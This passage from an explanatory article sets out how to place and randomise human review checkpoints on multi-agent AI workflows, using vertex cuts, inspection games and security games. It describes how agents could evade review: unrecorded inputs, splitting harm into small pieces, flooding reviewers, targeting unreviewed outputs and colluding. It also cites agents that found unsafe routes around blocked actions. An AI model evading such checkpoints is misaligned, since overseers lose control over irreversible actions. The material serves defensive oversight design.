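| Mathematics (OMEGA) | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 62.9% | 48.7% |

The last column matters more to a client who needs checked work. The savings there are smaller because the checks themselves still take time.

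After a correction, *Sherlock* has to decide whether the change affects later steps. For tasks that involve instructions or tools, it measures how much wording the original and corrected outputs share, and keeps the later work if they are similar enough. For code and mathematics, such measures were no better than chance, so the system always discards the later work.

The verifiers in these tests were language models that took seconds or minutes. A person may take hours, long enough for the agents to finish the whole job before a verdict on the plan arrives. In the five-output example, suppose someone has approved the plan and a perfect verdict on D will take three hours. If the agents wait, the longest analysis finishes 50 minutes after the verdict. If they run ahead, the analyses are ready when the verdict arrives, and D is right 90 percent of the time, so running ahead saves 45 minutes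 on average. The three analyses take 90 minutes of agent time in total, of which running ahead wastes only 9 minutes on average.

The risk grows when unreviewed outputs build on one another. If an output relies on five others and a reviewer rejects each with probability 0.1, there is a 41 percent chance that agents will have to redo it. That may be acceptable if only agent time is lost, but if a person has already approved the output, that approval lapses too. A team can let agents run ahead but delay human review of each output until someone has reviewed the outputs it relies on.

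Rolling back and rerunning a step can't recall an email, return a payment that someone has spent, or remove client data from an outside service. Work has to stop before irreversible actions like these until the reviewer approves them. Agents can still prepare everything up to that point, such as drafting the email or filling in the payment form. Reid and colleagues recommend automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for irreversible ones. Bun's placeholder value could be fixed in the code, but a fix couldn't undo the crashes users had already experienced.

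### Several agents sharing one person

When several outputs are waiting, a team must also decide which to review first. If every output needs a review and the team cares only about delay, it should divide each output's hourly cost of delay by its review time and start with the highest result. This is *Smith's rule*, from a 1956 paper on scheduling. Suppose a plan takes 10 minutes to review and its delay costs 30 an hour, while a dataset takes an hour to review and its delay costs 60 an hour. The total cost of delay is 75 if the team reviews the plan first and 95 if it reviews the dataset first.

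The problem is harder if agents can sometimes manage without the person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that each lack one fact. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the fact, continue with work that doesn't depend on it, or ask the person they all share. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The aim is to minimise the total cost of delays, searches, questions and answers.

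No score that depends only on an agent's own task always correctly identifies which agent the person should answer first. Wang and colleagues prove this with a three-task example. The penalty for each period of delay is 4 for task A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. One search finds the missing fact with probability 0.75 for A, 0.10 for B and 0 for C. The person is always available, and the penalties for searching and asking are small.

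| Tasks waiting | Total cost if the person answers A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A because delaying it does a lot of harm. B's search will probably fail, but waiting one more period for an answer does little harm. Once C is also waiting, the person should answer B first. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C needing the person, while answering B as A searches has a 75 percent chance of leaving only C. Scoring each task separately would rank A and B in the same order in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

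Finding the best policy exactly takes a dynamic programme whose size grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore approximate it with problems of one and two tasks, which a computer can solve exactly. Let Vᵢ be the lowest expected cost of task i if it has a person to itself, and Vᵢⱼ the lowest cost of tasks i and j if they share one. The difference

Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

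is the price of sharing. For example, suppose that two tasks can only wait for the person, who is available half of the time, and that delay costs 4 a period for one and 1 for the other. The person should answer the costlier task first. The other then waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2.

The *Pairwise Coordination Policy* estimates the future cost of all the tasks as the sum of all Vᵢ and all Δᵢⱼ. In each period, it chooses the actions with the lowest immediate cost plus expected future cost, observes what happens and repeats the calculation. A question therefore has to be worth the delay it causes the other agents.

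In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07 percent above the optimum and was at most 1.87 percent above it. Its cost was 18 percent lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 31 percent lower than asking in random order, and 29 percent lower than having each agent search once before asking. Most of these savings came from weighing searches against questions rather than from the prices of sharing, since the same method without the prices was within 1.24 percent of the optimum on average. The prices mattered more when many agents competed for the person's time, reducing costs by 2.3 percent with four tasks and by 12.1 percent with 48.

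Wang and colleagues also tested the policy on purchasing tasks that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carried out, with a script in place of the person. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, taking account of sharing saved an average of 11.2 percent, close to the 9.4 percent that the model predicts. It saved nothing when searches were expensive but the person was always available. The results varied widely between the ten sets of tasks in each condition.

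An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because it loses less time while it waits. In one example, giving the agent an extra unit of work raises from 50 to 75 percent the chance that the person has to answer, even though the agent acts optimally. A system that sends few questions is therefore not necessarily using the person's time well.

These results are about questions, which differ from reviews. In the model, every answer is correct and takes one period, while reviewers miss errors and may need anything from minutes to a day. A successful search also makes the question unnecessary, but a verifier's pass only makes an error less likely. The policy also needs estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the person is available. When it underestimated availability by 0.2, it did slightly worse than the version without prices.

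As in the example of A, B and C, the best review to do first can depend on what else is waiting. The team doesn't need the approximation for a short queue. Five outputs can be reviewed in only 120 orders, and a program can compare every order if the team can estimate how long each review will take and how much harm each delay would do.

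## What if agents act to avoid the checkpoints?

If agents can choose where errors go, the team can't rely on past error rates alone to decide what to review. It needs a checkpoint on every route to an irreversible action, and it should choose its other reviews partly at random.

Earlier sections treat errors as accidents, whose probabilities don't depend on which outputs the team reviews. An agent changes those probabilities if it knows which outputs the team reviews and does harm through others. In the five-output example with separate analyses, the dataset D is the best single output to review. If the team always reviews D, an agent can do harm through the plan P instead, and the client still loses all three analyses, worth 30. Reviewing D prevents none of this loss, even though D's error rate looks very low. A low average loss over past jobs is little reassurance either, because the agents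 in those jobs may not have been avoiding review.

Agents can come to avoid checkpoints without any intent to deceive. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, model a population whose members copy whatever has worked better for others. Similarly, a team that keeps the agents and instructions whose output passes review will tend to keep those whose faults are in places nobody checks. People who supply data or edit an agent's instructions may also avoid checkpoints on purpose.

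An agent may avoid checkpoints in three broad ways: relying on inputs that the task graph doesn't record, spreading harm over pieces too small to attract a review, or sending reviewers more than they can read attentively. Agents do find ways around controls. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which agents found other unsafe routes when 94 percent of unsafe actions were blocked. As a result, they completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings.

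### A checkpoint on every route

A *vertex cut* is a set of nodes that includes at least one node on every path from one part of a graph to another. If people review every output in the cut, nothing can pass between those parts without reaching a reviewer. A *minimum* vertex cut is one with the fewest nodes.

Suppose an agent reads a supplier's message, and the system later makes a payment. One route from the message to the payment runs through an invoice record, and another through an updated list of suppliers. These routes share no outputs in between, so one checkpoint can't cover both. In general, a team needs at least as many checkpoints as the largest number of routes that share no outputs in between. Karl Menger proved in 1927 that this number is also enough if the message doesn't feed the payment directly, a result now called *Menger's theorem*. Even with hundreds of routes, two well-placed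 checkpoints cover them all if no three routes are completely separate.

Standard algorithms find a minimum cut quickly by treating each output as a pipe of limited capacity and calculating how much can flow from the source to the action. The minimum cut has the fewest checkpoints if every output has a capacity of 1, and takes the least time to review if each output's capacity is its review time. In the five-output example, D alone cuts every path from the plan to the analyses. But if D takes two hours to review and each analysis takes 20 minutes, reviewing all three analyses takes half as long, and together they also cut every path from the plan to the client.

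Reviewing D also misses any harm that starts in the analyses, because a cut covers only harm that starts in it or upstream of it. If harm could start in any output, the cut has to include every output that feeds directly into the action. That means three checkpoints if agents send the analyses to the client separately, but only one if the analyses form a single report that a person reviews just before it goes out.

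A cut guarantees that harm reaches a reviewer, but not that the reviewer recognises it. With a catch rate of 80 percent, one cut lets through 20 percent of accidental errors. Two cuts in succession let through 4 percent if the two reviewers' misses are independent. Both figures could be much higher for errors that an agent chooses deliberately, since these may be the kind that reviewers tend to overlook. A catch rate measured with ordinary seeded errors is therefore too optimistic for this case.

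### Human checkpoints in existing workflows

A program can test whether human checkpoints form a cut. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents one that reads workflow graphs from four widely used agent frameworks. The edges in these graphs show which step can follow which, so the graphs can contain loops, unlike a task graph. For a given set of sensitive tools, the program deletes every human step and searches from the start of the workflow. If it can still reach a sensitive tool, there is a path to that tool with no human step. The test takes very little computing. A set of structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes.

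Xavier and colleagues tested the program on 18 small workflows. Five had structural defects, such as a step that leads nowhere or a loop that never ends. Ten failed a policy that requires at least one human step anywhere in the workflow. The other eight passed, but they could still have paths around their human steps. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and included known defects, and some of the ten did low-risk work that may not need a person, so these results don't show how common such problems are.

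Checking the graph can find problems that test runs miss. In one workflow, the program found a path on which nobody reviewed a drafted email, while ten simulated runs had all taken other paths. But some paths in a graph can never occur in practice, so a few of the program's warnings may be false alarms.

In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) analysed 6,003 public workflow templates for n8n, a platform on which users connect language models to services such as email and databases. They followed the connections from each language model for up to six steps to see whether its output could reach an external action.

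| What lies between a model's output and an external action | Share of workflows |
|---|---|
| Nothing that checks it | 26.5% |
| Automatic logic only, such as a condition or a format check | 41.8% |
| A person, on at least one path | 2.8% |
| No path to an external action found | 22.7% |
| No traceable model step | 6.2% |

In more than two-thirds of the workflows, a model's output could reach an outside service without any sign of a person on the way. The share with a person on every such path is probably lower than 2.8 percent, because a workflow needed only one path with a person to be counted in that row. The search for human steps was strict, however, and may have missed some. Not every external action is dangerous. Many of these workflows only store a record or post a message, and some templates are demonstrations that a company would add approvals to before using.

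### Keeping the recorded graph complete

A cut protects only against routes that the graph records. Reviewing every message in the AI Village, for example, would not have covered the empty file that misled its agents. *Agentproof* similarly assumes that the framework runs exactly the graph it has read, so someone has to repeat the check whenever agents add steps while they work. It also assumes that whoever can edit a workflow can't edit the program that checks it. For the same reason, agents shouldn't keep the only record of what they used. A log that the file system or database writes automatically is safer.

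The final checkpoint can be protected even if the dependency graph is incomplete. For example, if the payment system accepts a payment only when a person has approved that exact version, an unrecorded dependency further upstream can't be used to bypass the approval. It can still make the review harder, because the reviewer won't know to check the missing input. Checkpoints further upstream don't have this protection, because an unrecorded path may go around them.

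The system also needs a rule for approval requests that nobody answers. In one n8n template, approval leads to publication, rejection stops it, and a request that times out goes to a manager. An agent that floods the reviewer with requests can then delay the work, but it can't get unanswered requests approved.

### Choosing reviews at random

Cuts can take more reviews than a team has time for, and many outputs lead to no irreversible action. For these outputs, the team can make it hard to predict which ones it will review. Researchers have studied this as an *inspection game*, in which one side decides whether to inspect and the other decides whether to break the rules. Melvin Dresher analysed an early version for arms control in 1962, and Rudolf Avenhaus and others later extended the theory.

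These games usually have no stable outcome in which each side always makes the same choice. The other side breaks the rules if the inspector never inspects, which makes inspection worthwhile, and complies if the inspector always inspects, which makes inspection a waste. In the stable outcome, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

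Suppose a team can review only one of two outputs, and a review always catches harm. Harm would do 30 units of damage in the first output and 10 in the second. An agent will attack one of the outputs. It knows how the team chooses which output to review, but not which one the team has chosen this time.

| How the team chooses | Expected harm if the agent attacks the first output | Expected harm if it attacks the second | Worst case |
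|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Always the second | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Each with probability 0.5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| The first with probability 0.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Reviewing the first output with probability 0.75 limits the expected harm to 7.5, whatever the agent does. Always reviewing the same output limits it to 10 at best. Choosing by a fair coin is worse still, so random selection helps only if the probabilities reflect the harms.

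An agent that wants to do as much harm as possible will attack the second output 75 percent of the time, because the team guards the first more closely. A team that looks only at error rates might then move its reviews to the second output. But the value of a review also depends on the harm, so it is 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 for the first output and 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 for the second. The choice still matters despite the tie, because if the team always reviewed the same output, the agent would attack the other.

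*Security games* apply the same reasoning to guards and patrols, where an attacker can watch the defender's habits before choosing a target. An and Tambe report that Los Angeles International Airport has used one since 2007 to randomise road checkpoints and canine patrols, and that the US Federal Air Marshals have used another since 2009 to schedule marshals on flights.

### Setting the odds for many outputs

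The same method works for any number of outputs. Let hᵢ be the harm that output i could do, and suppose the team has time for m reviews. The probability of reviewing output i should be

qᵢ = max(0, 1 − v/hᵢ),

where the team adjusts v until the probabilities add up to m. The expected harm from attacking any output that has a chance of review is then hᵢ(1 − qᵢ) = v. Outputs that could do less harm than v need no review, since attacking them would gain the agent less than attacking the others.

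In the five-output example with separate analyses, a deliberate error causes harm of 30 in the plan or the dataset and 10 in an analysis. If we ignore accidental errors and assume that a review removes only the reviewed output's own error, the best way to place a single review is to toss a coin between the plan and the dataset. This limits the expected harm to 15, while always reviewing the same output leaves it at 30. With two reviews, the plan and the dataset should each have a 73 percent chance of review and each analysis an 18 percent chance, which limits the expected harm to 8.2.

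The plan was the least valuable output to review when errors were accidental, because it was rarely wrong. When an agent chooses where to do harm, that record is irrelevant, and the plan deserves as much attention as the dataset. With a combined report, an error in any of the five outputs causes a loss of 30, so each should have the same chance of review.

Most teams face accidents far more often than deliberate harm. In an ordinary job, always reviewing the dataset averts an average of 2.28 in accidental losses, and the coin toss averts 1.68, which is 0.60 less. In a job where an agent attacks, the expected loss, including accidental errors, is 10.8 lower with the coin toss than with always reviewing the dataset. The coin toss is therefore better if agents attack in more than about 5 percent of jobs. Below that rate, a team might still use it for a share of its jobs, just as it reviews a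 small random sample to estimate error rates.

Randomising is less useful when reviewers are imperfect. In the two-output example, if the catch rate is 80 percent, the team should review the first output 87.5 percent of the time, and the expected harm is 9. If the catch rate is below two-thirds, the team should always review the first output, because it is a more attractive target even when reviewed than the second output is when unreviewed.

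One review can sometimes reveal harm in several outputs. *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (Dahan, Sela and Amin, 2017) studies this for detectors in gas and water networks. Two numbers describe how hard a network is to watch. The first, n, is the smallest number of detector positions needed to watch every component. The second, k, is the largest number of components so far apart that no single detector could watch two of them. The paper proves that if both sides play as well as they can, a defender with b detectors detects between b/n and b/k of the attacks. This holds when b is smaller than n and there are fewer than k attacks.

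Rotating the detectors over the n positions gives the lower limit, because each position then has a detector b/n of the time. The upper limit holds because an attacker can spread attacks over the k distant components, so that each detector finds at most one. Suppose 20 reviews would cover every possible error, and 15 of those errors are too far apart for any review to reveal two. Five random reviews would then detect between 25 and 33 percent of errors. Dahan and colleagues assume that all components are equally important and that a detector never misses an attack within its range.

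The share also doesn't depend on the number of attacks, as long as there are fewer than k, so the defender doesn't need to know how many to expect. This helps against harm that an agent has split into pieces. If an agent spreads harm over ten outputs and each has an independent 20 percent chance of review, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one piece reaches a reviewer. But the reviewer must be able to recognise a single piece as harmful. Otherwise, someone has to review the pieces together, at the point in the graph where they combine. For the same reason, a rule that exempts every output below some level of harm should count related small outputs as one large one.

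### Spreading reviews over time

Outputs usually arrive one after another, and an agent may notice which ones people have reviewed. In Dresher's game, the inspector has m inspections to use over n periods, and the other side can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a more general version in which the other side can break the rules several times and gain a different amount each time.

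If being caught ends the game but carries no further penalty, the inspector should make every set of m inspection periods equally likely. To do this, the inspector inspects each period with a probability equal to the number of inspections left divided by the number of periods left. With three reviews for ten outputs, the first output has a 30 percent chance of review. The second output's chance is then 33 percent if the team skipped the first and 22 percent if the team reviewed it. Von Stengel proves that the best inspection probabilities don't depend on how many violations the other side intends, provided that any penalty is proportional to what the violation would have gained.

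The inspector can gain by announcing the odds of inspection in advance and sticking to them. Suppose the inspector has one inspection to use over two periods. If the other side breaks the rules and isn't caught, it gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If it is caught, it loses 1 and the inspector loses 0.5. With or without an announcement, the inspector should use the inspection in the first period with probability one-third. Without an announcement, the other side breaks the rules in the first period two-thirds of the time, and the inspector loses 0.67 on average. If the inspector publicly commits to the odds, the other side does no better by breaking the rules in the first period, so it complies, and the inspector's average loss falls to 0.33.

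All of that remaining loss comes from the periods after the inspector has run out of inspections, when the other side can safely break the rules. The same problem arises if an agent can see the review budget running out. One remedy is to give every output its own independent chance of review, so that no output is certain to go unreviewed. The number of reviews then varies. With ten outputs and a 30 percent chance each, the average is three reviews, but there will often be only one or two, or as many as five. Another remedy is to hide from the agents which outputs people have reviewed, which works only if corrections don't reveal this.

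Committing to the odds also means continuing to review at the same rate after a long run without problems, when the reviews seem to be a waste of time. If the team cuts back as soon as the agents behave well, announcing the odds served no purpose.

### Concentrating or spreading effort

A reviewer can also divide time between outputs. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for one inspector who watches two parties. If each extra hour spent on a party adds less to the probability of detection than the hour before, the inspector should divide the time between them. If each extra hour adds more than the hour before, the inspector should pick one party at random and spend all the time there.

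Human review can fall into either case because it takes time to become familiar with an output. The previous section's reviewer needs 10 minutes for this and then has about a 5 percent chance per minute of noticing an error. If the reviewer has an hour for two equally important outputs, dividing the time equally gives a 63 percent chance of detecting harm, whichever output it is in. Spending the whole hour on one output, chosen at random, lowers the chance to 46 percent. With only 20 minutes, dividing the time leaves none for finding errors, while spending it all on a random output gives a 20 percent chance of detection. Teams that are very short of time should therefore review a few randomly chosen outputs properly instead of glancing at everything.

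Some checks are hard to move, such as a verifier built into one step, so the team has to choose a fixed set that works well even against the worst attack. *Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (Krause, McMahan and colleagues, 2008) studies how to choose observations that must serve several possible objectives. Here, each objective is to detect one possible attack, and the aim is to maximize the chance of detecting the attack that is hardest to detect.

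The greedy algorithm can fail badly at this, even if adding checks has diminishing returns for detecting each attack. Suppose check 1 always detects attack X and never Y, check 2 always detects Y and never X, and check 3 detects either with probability 0.01. The team can choose two checks. Only check 3 improves the worst case by itself, so the greedy algorithm picks it first. Whichever check it adds next, one attack still has only about a 1 percent chance of detection. Checks 1 and 2 together would detect both attacks every time.

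The algorithm in the 2008 paper avoids this by setting a target for every attack. It greedily adds the check that most increases average progress towards the target, and progress beyond the target on one attack doesn't count. With a target of 1, check 1 makes half of the total progress and check 2 makes the other half, so the algorithm finds the best pair. By trying different targets, it finds a set at least as good as the best one of the permitted size, though its set may need to be somewhat larger and so require a larger review budget.

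A fixed set of checkpoints can still leave a gap that an agent learns to use. *Randomized Sensing in Adversarial Environments* (Krause, Roper and Golovin) gives an algorithm that finds nearly optimal probabilities for choosing a whole set at random. The algorithm requires only that adding checkpoints has diminishing returns for detecting each attack. A team could combine the two approaches, using fixed verifiers for the attacks those verifiers detect reliably and random human reviews for the rest.

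### When random review fails

The two-output example assumes that the team knows how much harm each output could do. Suppose the second output could do harm of 20, but the team estimated 10. If the team keeps reviewing the first output 75 percent of the time, the agent can cause expected harm of 15 by attacking the second. With the right figure, the team would have reviewed the first output 60 percent of the time and limited expected harm to 12. Even with the wrong estimate, random review does better than always reviewing the first output, which would have allowed harm of 20.

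Secrecy matters more, because an agent that learns which output the team has picked before it acts will attack the other one. The expected harm is then 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15, which is worse than the 10 from always reviewing the first output. It is safest to draw after the agents have submitted their work and the system has locked the versions, because there is then no choice to leak while the agents are working. Locking also prevents an agent from changing an output once it knows that a review is coming. However, a draw after submission comes too late to prevent the harm from an output that has already had irreversible effects.

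The example also assumes a single attack. Several agents built on the same model might act in the same way without communicating. If both outputs contain harm, the 75 percent rule again leaves expected harm of 15, and the team would do better to review the first output every time. But if the team withholds both outputs as soon as it finds harm in either, reviewing either one would prevent all of the harm. The team's response to a discovery can therefore matter more than how often it reviews each output. When agents might act together, one confirmed case of deliberate harm is a good reason to stop everything that depends on related agents until someone has checked it.

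In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose security games for auditing training data, evaluating models and deciding where to deploy them. They list several of these difficulties as open problems, including unknown harms, collusion between the people who label data, and audits that attackers can partly observe. They also note that many tasks consist of connected steps, which are hard to represent as separate targets. The paper proposes a research direction and reports no trial of these games on AI agents, so the record of security games at airports is only indirect evidence that such games would work here.

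Too many warnings from a verifier can also overload reviewers, as in Turan's fatigue model. A team can limit this by reserving part of the review budget for random checks, however many warnings arrive. If warnings exceed the rest of the budget, the agents wait.

### Whether penalties deter an AI

Inspection can reduce harm in two ways: by intercepting it and by discouraging it. Let l be the gain from an undetected violation, f the penalty for a detected one, and λ the catch rate. With inspection probability q, a violation gains (1 − λq) · l − λq · f on average, so it stops being worthwhile when q exceeds

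l / [λ(l + f)].

With a gain of 10, a penalty of 40 and a catch rate of 80 percent, the team has to review a quarter of outputs. If the penalty rises to 90, an eighth is enough.

A larger penalty doesn't always reduce violations, though. Kolokoltsov and colleagues cite Tsebelis's argument that it mainly reduces enforcement. Suppose a review takes 2 hours and saves 10 hours if it catches a violation. With a catch rate of 80 percent, reviewing is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of outputs contain violations. If violations become rarer than that, the team stops reviewing and violations increase again. The violation rate therefore settles at a quarter, whatever the penalty. (In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' own model, the inspector keeps the fines, so larger fines do reduce violations.) A team that commits to its review rate in advance avoids this cycle because it keeps reviewing when violations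 are rare.

All of this assumes that the party under review cares about the penalty. Kim and colleagues apply the theory mainly to people and institutions, which can lose money, contracts or their reputation. An AI agent has no money of its own to lose. Its developers can withdraw or retrain it, but it isn't clear that this prospect affects what it does during a job. Training a model on the results of reviews could make violations less common, but it could equally teach the model to produce violations that reviewers don't notice, since training rewards an unnoticed violation in the same way as compliance.

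The limit of 7.5 in the two-output example doesn't depend on deterrence, because it includes only the harm that reviews intercept. A team can test for deterrence by telling some agents that people will review most of their outputs and telling others that reviews are rare, then checking everything both groups produce. If violations are equally common in both groups, the team should set its review rate by the harm that reviews intercept.
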